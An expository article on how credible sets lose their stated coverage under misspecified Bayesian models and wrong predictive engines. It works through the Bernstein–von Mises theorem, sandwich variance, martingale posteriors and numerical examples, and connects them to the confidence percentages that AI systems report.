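# Credible sets from wrong predictive models, and what they imply for the confidence statements of AI systems

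## Credible sets, coverage and wrong models

A credible set is a range of values that, according to a Bayesian analysis, contains an unknown quantity with a stated probability, usually 95%. Researchers report it beside an estimate, much as others report a confidence interval, to show how far off the estimate could be. The stated probability depends on a statistical model, which is a family of probability distributions that the analyst assumes includes the one that produced the data. If none of them matches that distribution, a 95% set can contain the true value in far fewer than 95% of studies, or in nearly all of them. Statisticians showed this for ordinary Bayesian models some time ago, and in 2026 they proved similar results for methods that replace the usual model with a rule for predicting further data. Many AI systems are also prediction rules, and some attach percentages to their answers.

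### The mean of normal data

A Bayesian analyst supplies a model, which gives the probability of any dataset for each possible value of a parameter θ, and a prior, which is a probability distribution over θ before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product to give the posterior, the probability distribution over θ given the data. A credible set is any set of θ values that holds a chosen share of the posterior probability, called its nominal level.

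Fong, Holmes and Walker (2022) use a very simple example in *Martingale posterior distributions*. The observations are normal with unknown mean θ and known variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. After n observations the posterior is normal, with mean equal to the sum of the observations divided by n + 1 and variance 1/(n + 1). They generated ten observations with θ = 2 and got a posterior mean of 1.84. The posterior standard deviation is √(1/11), about 0.30. Since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, the 95% credible set runs from 1.25 to 2.43.

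This set contains 2, but one success doesn't show how often the recipe works. Coverage is how often, over repeated datasets, a set built by the same recipe contains the true value. A 95% confidence interval has coverage of at least 95% by definition, whatever the value of θ. The definition of a credible set doesn't require this. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) explains that the confidence statement treats θ as fixed and the endpoints as random, while the credible statement treats the data as fixed and θ as random. We therefore have to work out whether a 95% credible set also has 95% coverage.

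In the example, the prior pulls the posterior mean towards 0 by θ/(n + 1) on average, where θ is the true mean. With ten observations, the coverage of the 95% set is 96% if the true mean is 0, 92% if it is 2 and 86% if it is 3. With 100 observations, coverage is 95%, 95% and 94%, and with 1,000 all three round to 95%. The prior's pull shrinks like 1/n, faster than the width of the set, which shrinks like 1/√n, so with enough data the prior has almost no effect on coverage.

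The coverage of a 95% credible set, averaged over values of θ drawn from the prior, is exactly 95% at every sample size. Bayes' rule by itself guarantees only this. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish this prior-averaged coverage from coverage at each single θ, and Owen (2025) notes in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* that a credible interval is calibrated for others who share the prior, but not for everyone.

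### Why the match holds for a correct model

The fading of the prior is an instance of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Laplace had a result of this sort in 1820, and the versions by Bernstein and von Mises date from 1917 and 1931. Suppose that the model is correct, so that the data really come from the member of the family with parameter θ₀. Suppose also that the model is smooth with finitely many parameters, that different parameter values give different distributions, and that the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of θ₀. Then for large n

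posterior of θ ≈ Normal( θ̂, 1 / (n · I) ),

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable) and I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation tells about θ. In the example I is 1 and θ̂ is the sample average.

The formula yields coverage because, when the model is correct, θ̂ varies around θ₀ across repeated datasets with the same variance, 1/(n · I). An interval that extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations to either side of θ̂ therefore also extends 1.96 sampling standard deviations, and contains θ₀ 95% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, conclude that such credible sets are valid confidence sets. Kleijn (2013), in *Semiparametric posterior limits*, presents the theorem as the reason why credible sets and confidence sets, which are so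 close in concept, are also close mathematically.

The agreement is between the posterior variance, which the analyst computes from the model, and the sampling variance of θ̂, which depends on the process that actually generates the data. The two are equal when the model is correct.

Even then, the theorem describes a limit and does not give the sample size needed to get close to it. Owen cites a calculation by Hesterberg for a comparable large-sample interval, Student's t interval for a mean. With exponentially distributed data, it takes at least 4,815 observations to bring the error on each side within a quarter of a percentage point of its nominal 2.5%. The theorem also does not cover every model. Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, warns against expecting it to hold in any generality for models with infinitely many parameters, but proves that, under a condition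 on the prior, an analyst can still enlarge credible sets to give them the right coverage in large samples.

### Misspecified models and the best-fitting value

A model is misspecified if no value of its parameter reproduces the distribution that generated the data. Analysts sometimes choose such a model knowingly. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) gives the example of approximating a complex dependence among many variables by dependence between pairs, because the full model takes too long to compute. More often nobody knows the true distribution and the model is a reasonable guess. Owen points out that an interval derived from a parametric family then carries uncertainty beyond its stated percentage, because it is unclear how much violations of the model affect the interval.

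A misspecified model has no true parameter value. As data accumulate, its posterior concentrates around the best-fitting value, the θ at which the model is closest to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the model's density. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

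Suppose the data are waiting times from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the analyst keeps the normal model with variance 1. The only part of the divergence that depends on θ is half the average of (y − θ)², which is smallest when θ equals the true mean. The best-fitting value is therefore 1, although no normal distribution looks much like an exponential one. With more data, the posterior concentrates around 1, which is the right answer for an analyst who wants the mean waiting time. An analyst who wants the median will get the same answer, because the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, but the median of this exponential distribution is 0.69, and more data will not move the posterior towards it. We therefore need a separate term, the target quantity, for the feature of the true distribution that a report is about. Bochkina notes that much of the literature takes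 the best-fitting value to be the quantity of interest, and that some work treats the case where they differ.

The exponential distribution with mean 1 also has variance 1, so here even the width of the credible set happens to be correct. Under a wrong model the two variances generally differ, and the set can be overconfident or conservative depending on the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved this result, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) extends it to models with several layers of unknowns.

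### Uncertainty as data not yet seen

A posterior can also come from predictions alone. Fong and colleagues start from the fact that anyone who had seen the entire population would know its mean exactly. On this view, uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about the missing observations.

In the normal example, after ten observations, the model's distribution for the eleventh is normal with mean 1.84 and variance 1 + 1/11. We can draw a value from it, add the value to the data as though it were real, update the posterior mean, and draw the twelfth from the updated distribution. As we repeat this, the posterior mean changes less and less and converges to a number that differs from run to run.

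Each new draw shifts the posterior mean, and these shifts are uncorrelated, so the variance of the final numbers is the sum of the variances of the shifts. After n observations, the next shift has variance 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which equals 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2). When these variances are summed over all future draws, every term cancels except 1/(n + 1), which is the posterior variance from Bayes' rule. Fong and colleagues ran the simulation for 1,000 steps, and the distribution of the final values was very close to the exact posterior. A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 implies that the match is exact in the limit.

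This procedure needs only predictions, so they can come from any source, not just from a prior and a likelihood (the model's probability for the observed data, as a function of θ). A predictive engine is any rule that gives a distribution for the next observation from the observations so far. The predictive posterior is then the distribution of the target quantity over many imagined continuations of the data. The appeal is practical as well as philosophical, because good predictors exist for many problems in which nobody could write down a believable prior. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) lists applications from quantile estimation to tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. An engine can be wrong, as a model can, and its imagined continuations then differ systematically from the data that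 would really have come.

### Three reports that share a name

The word "uncertainty" covers several kinds of statement, and the normal example gives three of them from the same ten observations. The 95% credible set for the mean, a fixed quantity that nobody observes, runs from 1.25 to 2.43. The 95% prediction interval for the eleventh observation, which will soon be recorded, runs from −0.21 to 3.89. An analyst might also report the probability of an event, such as a 13% chance that the eleventh observation is above 3.

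More data narrow the credible set much more than the prediction interval. With 1,000 observations, the width of the credible set falls from 1.18 to 0.12, while that of the prediction interval falls only from 4.09 to 3.92 and will never be much smaller. This is because the variance of the next observation is 1 + 1/(n + 1). The 1/(n + 1) term is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and the 1 is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in outcomes that would remain. Haußmann and colleagues add that the line between the two often depends on the model. For example, the roll of a die is random only for someone who does not track its motion in detail.

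One can check a prediction interval by waiting to see whether the outcome falls inside it, but checking a credible set requires knowing the true value, which is usually unknown outside simulations.

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* describes a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which the forecaster assigns a probability of 30% occur, and likewise for other percentages. This event calibration is measured over many different cases, whereas coverage of a fixed quantity is measured over many datasets that might have arisen about the same unknown. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect event calibration, but that record is no evidence about the coverage of anyone's interval for the town's average rainfall.

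The two ideas coincide in one setting. If θ were drawn afresh from the analyst's prior for each new problem, and the model were correct, 95% credible sets would contain θ in 95% of problems, which is event calibration for the event "θ lies in the set". Dawid proved a related result, that a coherent Bayesian, one whose probabilities are mutually consistent, expects to be well calibrated. But this expectation is calculated from the Bayesian's own probabilities, so someone with a wrong model also expects to be well calibrated, even though the actual frequencies may not match their probabilities.

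Definitions of "calibrated" vary. Wang and colleagues call a credible set calibrated if its coverage in large samples is at least the nominal level, so even a set that is far too wide qualifies. Haußmann and colleagues treat coverage above the nominal level as underconfidence, which they count as a form of miscalibration. They also caution that correct coverage does not show that a model is correct.

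### The question

Coverage provably can fail when the model or the engine is wrong. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, show that with a wrong engine coverage can be 100% or arbitrarily close to zero. In a regression example from Wang and colleagues, nominal 95% sets cover the true coefficient 78.5% of the time. People disagree about whether these theorems apply to the percentages that AI systems report and, where they do, whether the predictions behind those percentages are accurate enough to keep the error small.

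## How a wrong likelihood changes the width and centre of a credible set

Between 1966 and 2012, statisticians worked out how much a wrong likelihood distorts the width of a credible set in large samples and how far it moves the centre. They first studied where the posterior concentrates.

### Where the posterior concentrates

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to the posterior as data accumulate when the model may be wrong. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter values, among those the prior allows, that make the model fit the true distribution best. If the model is correct, the only such value is the true one. A wrong model can have several, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles into a fixed distribution over them.

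Suppose an analyst assumes that a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, gives both possibilities the same prior probability, and then tosses a fair coin. Both values are equally far from the true probability. The posterior odds for three quarters over one quarter are 3 to the power of (heads minus tails), and with a fair coin that difference drifts far from zero in both directions, repeatedly returning to zero in between. After 100 tosses, there is a 62% chance that the posterior gives more than 99% of its probability to one of the two wrong values. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is 96%. Which value the posterior favours depends only on chance.

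Many common models avoid this. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single value, and finds that this happens under mild assumptions for exponential models, a class that includes the normal and the Poisson. θ* denotes the best-fitting value when there is only one.

### Curvature and score variance

Two properties of the likelihood determine the width of the credible set and the width it ought to have. The log-likelihood of one observation, log p(y | θ), measures how well θ fits that observation. Its slope in θ is the score, which is positive when a slightly larger θ would fit the observation better. Averaged over the true distribution, the score at θ* is zero. Now define, with both averages over the true distribution and both derivatives at θ*,

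H = − average of the second derivative of log p(y | θ),

J = average of the squared score.

The curvature H measures how quickly the average fit gets worse as θ moves away from θ*. The variance of the score, J, measures how much the direction in which θ should move varies from one observation to the next.

H determines the width of the posterior. Near the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the log-likelihood of all n observations is roughly a constant minus nH(θ − θ̂)²/2. Exponentiating this gives the shape of a normal density with variance 1/(nH), and with enough data the prior hardly changes it.

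The sampling variance of θ̂ also depends on J. The scores sum to zero at θ̂, so θ̂ − θ* is approximately the average score at θ* divided by H. An average of n independent scores has variance J/n, so θ̂ has variance J/(nH²). With several parameters, H and J are matrices and the variance is H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, called the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

If the model is correct, H and J both equal the Fisher information, and the sandwich variance reduces to 1/(nH), the posterior variance. H and J may differ if the model is wrong.

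*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) brought these facts about θ̂ into one framework. White credits Berk and Peter Huber with first asking, independently, whether the estimate still converges when the model is wrong. White showed that it does, that the usual significance tests are invalid in that case, and that the limit may not be the parameter the analyst cares about.

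Thirty years later, Kleijn and van der Vaart proved the corresponding theorem for the whole posterior. They remark that earlier authors had studied where the posterior concentrates and how its mean behaves, but seem to have neglected its full shape. Their theorem shows that under a wrong model the posterior approaches a normal distribution with centre θ̂ and variance 1/(nH), which does not include the score variance J. The posterior mean, however, varies from dataset to dataset with the sandwich variance, as θ̂ does.

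Notation differs between the papers. Bochkina writes D for the curvature and V for the score variance, while Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) swap the two letters in *Variational bagging*. The introduction of Kleijn and van der Vaart's paper mistakenly contains the inverse of the sandwich, but the formula later in the paper is right.

### The coverage rule

For one parameter, the coverage of θ* now takes a line of algebra. A credible set with nominal level 95% runs from θ̂ − z·p to θ̂ + z·p, where p is the posterior standard deviation and z is 1.96. It contains θ* whenever θ̂ lies within z·p of θ*. Since θ̂ is approximately normal around θ* with true sampling standard deviation s, this happens with probability

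coverage = 2Φ(z·r) − 1, where r = p/s = √(H/J)

and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When r is 1, coverage equals the nominal level. The rule gives these values for a nominal 95% set:

| True sampling variance divided by posterior variance | r | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 99.99% |
| 1/2 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 67% |
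| 16 | 0.25 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 16% |

Moderate errors in the variance have a moderate effect on coverage. The coverage of a 95% set falls below one half only when the true sampling variance is more than about 8.4 times the posterior variance. Raising the nominal level only partly compensates for the error. When the posterior standard deviation is half the true sampling standard deviation, a 99% set has 80% coverage.

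The error has no bound, however. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a normal model with variance 1, fitted to data whose true variance is σ². Here r is 1/σ, so coverage approaches 0% as σ grows and 100% as σ shrinks.

### Counts that vary too much or too little

Suppose a museum records its visitors each hour and an analyst fits a Poisson model, in which a single parameter λ is both the mean and the variance of the counts. The log-likelihood of a count y is y·log λ − λ plus a term without λ, so its first derivative, the score, is y/λ − 1 and its second derivative is −y/λ². The score averages zero when λ equals the true mean μ, so μ is the best-fitting value whatever distribution the counts have. If the analyst wants to estimate the mean, the wrong likelihood therefore does not shift the centre of the credible set away from it.

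For the width, averaging over the true distribution gives H = 1/μ and J = (true variance)/μ². The posterior variance is then μ/n, and the sandwich variance is (true variance)/n, as expected, because θ̂ is the average count. So r = √(μ/(true variance)).

Now suppose visitors come in groups of four, which arrive at random at an average of five groups an hour. The mean count is 20 and the variance is 80, four times the mean. After 100 hours the posterior standard deviation is 0.45, and the 95% set extends 0.88 to either side of the average. The true sampling standard deviation is 0.89, so r is one half and the set covers the mean 67% of the time. The set is too narrow because, under the likelihood, four people who came together count as four independent pieces of evidence about the arrival rate.

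More data does not improve the coverage. After 10,000 hours both standard deviations are a tenth of what they were, but r is still one half and coverage is still 67%. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, states more generally that the effect of a wrong likelihood, unlike that of the prior, usually remains however much data the analyst collects.

A wrong likelihood can also make the interval too wide. Suppose a clinic has 20 appointments a day and each patient turns up with probability three quarters, independently of the others. Attendance has a mean of 15 and a variance of 3.75, a quarter of the mean. The Poisson model gives r = 2 and coverage of 99.99%. Because the interval almost always contains the true mean, the error is unlikely to be noticed. But the interval is twice as wide as it should be, and the clinic would need four times as much data for the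 Poisson model to give an interval as narrow as the correct model gives with the existing data.

Jewson also sets out a defence of using the posterior when the model is wrong. One can derive Bayes' rule without assuming a true model, because the posterior is the distribution that best balances fit to the data, measured by the log-likelihood, against closeness to the prior. This is a coherent reason to compute a posterior, but it does not justify its width. If we multiply the log-likelihood by a constant, the same value of θ still fits best, but the large-sample posterior variance is divided by that constant. In the museum example a factor of one quarter would give the right width, but we can learn this only by knowing how visitors actually arrive or estimating it from the data.

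### Several parameters

Learning the noise variance from the data solves the problem for the mean of a single sample, but it can fail in regression. For example, an analyst might fit a straight line with an intercept, a slope and normal noise of constant but unknown variance. If the covariate x is standard normal and the true noise has standard deviation |x|, the data scatter more at the extremes. The best-fitting intercept and slope are still the true ones, and the best-fitting noise variance is 1, the correct average.

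The intercept's 95% credible set has 95% coverage. For the slope, the sampling variance is three times the posterior variance, and coverage is 74%. Observations with large x influence the slope most and are also the noisiest, so an average noise variance understates the slope's uncertainty. Good coverage for the intercept therefore doesn't imply good coverage for the slope. Because the mismatch between sampling and posterior variance differs between parameters, a single multiplier on the log-likelihood cannot in general correct every parameter, as Jewson notes.

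Approximate computation can also make a credible set too narrow. Many analysts replace the exact posterior with mean-field variational Bayes, a faster approximation that treats the parameters as independent. Fan and colleagues review results showing that in large samples this approximation keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. If two parameters have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the approximate variance of each is then 19% of the exact one. By the coverage rule, a 95% set for either parameter covers the true value 61% of the time, even when the model is correct.

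### When the best-fitting value misses the target

The percentages so far concern coverage of θ*. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, define success in the same way and call a credible set well calibrated if in large samples it contains θ*, or a function of it, with exactly the nominal probability. A set can pass this test and still almost never contain the target quantity. (Some statisticians doubt that θ* is worth covering at all.)

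Let d be the distance between θ* and the target, divided by the sampling standard deviation that θ̂ would have with a single observation. Then

coverage of the target = Φ(z·r − d√n) − Φ(−z·r − d√n).

When d is zero, this reduces to the earlier rule. Otherwise the sample size also matters, because the set shrinks around θ* as the sample grows, while the distance from θ* to the target does not change.

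Suppose a job has eleven stages, whose durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour each, and an analyst wants the median time for the whole job. The total has a mean of 11 hours, a standard deviation of 3.32 and a median of 10.67. Its distribution is only mildly skewed, so the analyst fits a normal model with a free variance. The fitted variance and the width of the credible set for the centre of the distribution are both correct. But, as in the earlier example of waiting times, the posterior concentrates at the mean, which is a tenth of a standard deviation above the true median.

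| Jobs observed | Half-width of the 95% set, in standard deviations | Coverage of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.39 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 900 | 0.07 | 15% |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.1% |

With 25 observations the error is barely noticeable. From about 385 observations on, the gap is larger than the half-width, and the set misses the median more than half the time. At 2,500 it almost always misses, while the analyst reports the narrowest interval so far. The estimate is no worse than before, and is never off by much more than 20 minutes once the sample is large, but the uncertainty reported with it has become less accurate.

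Widening the set by a fixed factor only delays the loss of coverage. Doubling its width raises coverage to 14% at 2,500 observations, but coverage is again practically zero at 10,000. Replacing the posterior variance with the sandwich variance also changes only the width, so it does not correct the centre.

A few outliers in otherwise ordinary data can produce a gap of this size. Jewson explains that the best-fitting value is sensitive to outliers and to the tails of the model because the penalty for an observation is its negative log-likelihood, which grows without limit as the observation's probability under the model approaches zero. If one reading in a hundred is too high by ten standard deviations, the best-fitting mean of a normal model rises by a tenth of a standard deviation of the good readings. An analyst who wants the mean of the good readings then has much the same problem as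 the one who wanted the median.

### What the theorems require

The conditions in Kleijn and van der Vaart are close to those for a correct model. For independent observations from one distribution, they require a unique best-fitting value θ* in the interior of the parameter space, a log-likelihood that is smooth enough near θ*, and a positive curvature H in every direction. The prior density must be continuous and positive around θ*. There must also be tests that can separate θ* from values a fixed distance away. Such tests exist, for example, when the parameter space is closed and bounded and the densities vary continuously with the parameter.

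This theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters. Bochkina describes a version with explicit error bounds for finite samples, in which the normal approximation is accurate when the number of observations is much larger than the cube of the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, this condition requires many more than a million observations. The bound may be pessimistic, but it does not justify applying the coverage rule to a model with thousands of parameters and a modest dataset.

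A later paper, *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, was motivated by a problem in cosmology, where researchers replace a complicated model of the early universe's radiation with a normal approximation. Published error bars for the universe's expansion rate do not overlap, and it is unclear whether the approximate models or statistical error cause the disagreement. Models of this kind can violate a condition in the 2012 theorem that limits how strongly extreme observations affect the log-likelihood, so the paper proves a version without that condition, which also allows observations that are not identically distributed. If the normal approximation has the correct mean and covariance for every parameter value, and these identify the parameter, then the best-fitting value is the true one, so the credible set has the right centre and only its width can be wrong.

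Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, removes most of the smoothness conditions for models whose log-likelihood and log-prior are both concave in the parameter. Brunel uses "misspecified" in a narrower sense, for cases where the data come from a member of the family but the prior gives no probability to the neighbourhood of the true parameter. Suppose an analyst is sure that a normal mean cannot be negative, and the true mean is −1. With variance 1 and 100 observations, the posterior concentrates just above zero, and its 95% set runs from 0 to about 0.03. More data move the set closer to zero, but it never includes negative values. The prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate, but only if the prior gave some probability to the neighbourhood of the true value. The coverage rule does not apply in this example because the posterior shrinks like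 1/n rather than 1/√n and looks exponential instead of normal.

### A regression in which the posterior prefers the wrong models

Even when a unique best-fitting value exists, the posterior may need very many observations to concentrate near it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed this in simulations of an ordinary regression problem. The analyst averages over linear models that range from no covariates to 50 or 100, using standard priors. Only the first four covariates have nonzero true coefficients, each equal to 0.1.

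In the control experiment, the noise has constant variance 1/40 and the models are correct. In the other experiment, each observation depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, all covariates and the outcome are zero. On tails, the covariates are drawn as before and the noise variance is 1/20. The average noise variance is therefore still 1/40, and the best-fitting model is still the one with four covariates and the true coefficients. It also has the correct average squared prediction error. The models are wrong only in assuming that the noise variance is constant.

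With correct models the posterior performed very well, and equally well whether the largest model had 50 covariates or 100. With wrong models it shifted to larger and larger models as data came in, predicted badly, and understated its own squared error. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed more data with 100 covariates than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many covariates. They did not prove this, though Grünwald and Langford had proved a similar failure in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

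The points at zero cause the trouble, even though they lie exactly on the true regression line. Bayes' rule favours models that gave the observations higher probability in advance. A large model with uncertain coefficients makes vague predictions when the covariates are large and sharp ones when they are zero. Averaging over its coefficients therefore imitates the changing noise, which no single set of coefficients can do. The average can assign higher probability to the data than the best single distribution in the model, so large models gain posterior probability while their coefficients are still far from the truth.

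This does not contradict the theorems. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved concentration around the best-fitting distributions for infinite-dimensional models too, but Grünwald and van Ommen point out that such results need considerably stronger conditions than those for correct models. With a finite number of covariates, the posterior does eventually concentrate around the best-fitting distribution, but that doesn't help an analyst with a few hundred observations.

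Bochkina attributes the effect instead to a prior that was too strong for the amount of data, and shows that a weaker one would bring the posterior close to the best-fitting value. But the calculation does not match the original experiment. It replaces the points at zero with points of lower but positive noise, and it sets one parameter of the prior on the noise to 40, where Grünwald and van Ommen used 1/40. Their prior also worked very well when the models were correct, and a uniform prior over the models gave indistinguishable results in the runs where they tried it. These results suggest that the likelihood is the cause. It is less clear how often real data produce the effect. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose a nasty example, and leave the question to further study.

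## How a wrong predictive engine does the same without a likelihood

In the museum example, the Poisson model gave intervals that were too narrow because it treated the hourly counts as more regular than they were. An analyst who only predicts the next hour's count, without writing down a likelihood or prior, can end up with the same wrong interval. Fong and colleagues called misspecification an open question for the predictive approach when they introduced it, and Frazier and Wang answered a large part of that question in May 2026.

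### Predictive resampling with any engine

In the normal example, each imagined observation joins the data before the next draw. Fong and colleagues call this procedure predictive resampling, and it works the same way with any engine. Each run starts from the n real observations and continues until further draws hardly change the target quantity. The analyst computes that quantity from the real and imagined values together and stores the result. After several thousand runs, the range that holds the middle 95% of the stored results is a 95% credible set. The runs are independent, so a computer can do them in parallel.

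One simple engine picks a value at random from the dataset so far. Battiston and Cappello (2026) point out in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* that predictive resampling with this engine is the same as the Bayesian bootstrap, a method from 1981. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it can never draw a value that isn't in the data.

For the museum, the engine might be a Poisson distribution whose mean is the average count so far. After 100 hours with an average of 20, the first imagined count comes from a Poisson distribution with mean 20. If that count is 26, the average rises to 20.06, and the next count comes from a Poisson distribution with that mean.

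### Why the spread for a mean is about v/n

Let m_t be the average of the first t values, real or imagined. Suppose the engine's next draw y has mean m_t and variance v. Adding y to the data changes the average to

m_{t+1} = m_t + (y − m_t) / (t + 1).

The surprise, y − m_t, has mean zero and variance v. The average moves by 1/(t + 1) of the surprise, so the move has variance v/(t + 1)². As in the normal example, the variances of the moves add up over the whole run:

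variance of the final average = v · (1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + …) ≈ v/n.

The approximation is good because 1/(t + 1)² lies between 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)) and 1/(t(t + 1)). Summed over t from n onward, these bounds come to 1/(n + 1) and 1/n respectively, by the same cancellation as before.

The true variance of the observations does not appear in this sum. It does determine how much the average of the real data varies from one dataset to another, which is (true variance)/n. The coverage rule from the previous section therefore applies with r² equal to v divided by the true variance, which is Frazier and Wang's formula for a mean:

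coverage = 2Φ( z · √(v / true variance) ) − 1.

The Poisson engine has v = 20, while the true variance of the counts is 80, so a 95% set covers the mean 67% of the time, as with the Poisson likelihood. If the engine is instead a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the data so far, its variance is about 80 and coverage rises to about 95%, even though it predicts fractions of visitors and, about once in 80 draws, a negative number. To cover the mean at the stated rate, an engine therefore needs the right mean and variance, but its predictions don't have to look realistic.

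Every run has to stop at some point, and stopping at N values in total omits a variance of about v/N. A run that starts from ten real observations and stops at 30 therefore omits a third of the variance. Fong and Yiu (2024), in *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors*, add one final normal draw that has the missing variance. With ten exponential observations, stopping at 30 and adding this draw gave a result very close to that of a run to 20,000.

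Fong and Yiu also extend the v/n rule from means to other parameters. Their engine is a parametric family, such as the Poisson, with the current estimate plugged in. After the t-th value, the estimate moves by 1/t times the score divided by the Fisher information I. This move has variance 1/(t²I), so in large samples the posterior variance is 1/(nI). This holds even if the family is wrong, as long as the estimate from the real data converges. The estimate sets the centre of the posterior and the engine sets its width, so an analyst can choose the two separately.

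If the family is correct and the estimate is as precise as maximum likelihood, the credible set has the right width. Fong and Yiu note that if the family is wrong, the posterior variance no longer matches the sampling variance of the estimate and coverage fails, as it does for an ordinary posterior. They suggest multiplying every move by a constant a, which multiplies the posterior variance by a². In the museum example, a = 2 would work. With several parameters, a can be a matrix, which can correct the whole covariance, whereas a multiplier on the log-likelihood only rescales it. But the analyst still has to get the right a from a source other than the engine.

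### Where the predictive posterior concentrates, and how wide it is

Frazier and Wang treat engines and target quantities in general. Let T be the rule that computes the target quantity from a distribution, and let P₀ be the true distribution. A single run produces a completed dataset, with distribution P_N. F_n is the distribution this dataset would have if the run never stopped, and F⋆ is the distribution that F_n approaches as the number of real observations grows. The error of one posterior draw is then

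T(P_N) − T(P₀) = [T(P_N) − T(F_n)] + [T(F_n) − T(F⋆)] + [T(F⋆) − T(P₀)].

The first bracket is the error from stopping the run, and more computation removes it. The middle bracket is the random variation that gives the posterior its width, and it shrinks as real data accumulate. The last bracket is the engine's bias for the target quantity, which neither more computation nor more data removes.

Let b be the distance between T(F_n) and the true value T(P₀). By their Theorem 1, for any large number M, all but a share 1/M of the posterior probability lies within b + Mε of the true value, where ε is a small distance that usually shrinks like 1/√n. If b goes to zero, the posterior concentrates on the true value, which can happen even if the engine never comes to resemble the true distribution. For example, a normal engine finds the mean of skewed data.

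Theorem 2 describes the width. In large samples, √n times the distance from T(F⋆) follows a limiting distribution that depends on how F_n fluctuates around F⋆ and how sensitive the target quantity is to small changes in the distribution at F⋆. Both are properties of the engine. When F⋆ differs from P₀, the theorem does not guarantee that the width matches the sampling variation of the estimate.

Frazier and Wang center this limit on the fixed value T(F⋆), which is a little misleading. For any one dataset, the posterior is centered on the estimate from that dataset, as in Fong and Yiu's theorem, and the coverage formula relies on that estimate varying between datasets.

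Frazier and Wang describe one condition of the theorems as arguably the strictest: given the real data, the distribution of the imagined data must converge at the usual rate, with errors of order 1/√N. They can check this for a normal engine, but say it is much harder to check for complex ones. No one has yet shown that the condition holds for an engine such as TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on synthetic tables of data, so the theorem describes only what happens if it does.

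### What the martingale condition guarantees

Fong and colleagues require that, given the data so far, the next observation and the one after it have the same predicted distribution. Equivalently, the current prediction must equal the average of the possible predictions after the next observation, which makes the sequence of predictions a martingale. The predictions then converge as the run gets longer, so the posterior exists, and resampling does not change them on average.

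Battiston and Cappello show that existence requires less than the martingale condition. They let the two predicted distributions differ by up to ξ_t after t observations, measured by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the ξ_t have a finite sum, the predictions still converge, and imagined observations far along the run behave as if their order carried no information. Battiston and Cappello call such sequences almost conditionally identically distributed. Kernel density estimates, which smooth the data into a curve, and an online version of the random forest both produce such sequences, though neither meets the martingale condition.

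Frazier and Wang use this result to ask how biased an engine can be and still yield a posterior. They add a bias c_t to both the mean and the variance of the normal engine after t observations. A posterior exists if c_t/t and the successive changes in c_t have finite sums, which is true of c_t = 1/√t. In their simulation with ten real observations, the posterior under this bias settled in a region that excluded the observed mean and variance.

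More real data would not restore coverage. The biases push the average up by the sum of c_t/(t + 1), which for c_t = 1/√t comes to about 2/√n. If the data have standard deviation 1, the posterior standard deviation is about 1/√n, so the interval sits two posterior standard deviations too high at every sample size and covers the true mean 48% of the time. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The posterior still concentrates on the true mean, because 2/√n goes to zero, so it can be accurate in large samples and still have poor coverage.

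This engine breaks the martingale condition, but meeting it would not have guaranteed coverage or accuracy, because the condition compares the engine's predictions only with its own later predictions. The predictions of any ordinary Bayesian model meet the condition exactly, whatever process generated the real data. If an analyst assumes a normal distribution with variance 1 and the true variance is 16, the predictions form a martingale, but a 95% set covers the mean 38% of the time. If the analyst uses the same normal model to estimate the median of skewed data, the predictions still form a martingale, but the posterior concentrates on the wrong number.

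Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* that, for yes-or-no data, the martingale condition fixes the mean of the posterior but not its variance or shape. Suppose the posterior mean for the failure rate of a component is 0.1. The posterior could put all its probability on 0.1, or half on 0.01 and half on 0.19. Four components are more than six times as likely to fail together under the second posterior than under the first. A chosen engine gives a definite spread, but the martingale condition restricts that spread only a little.

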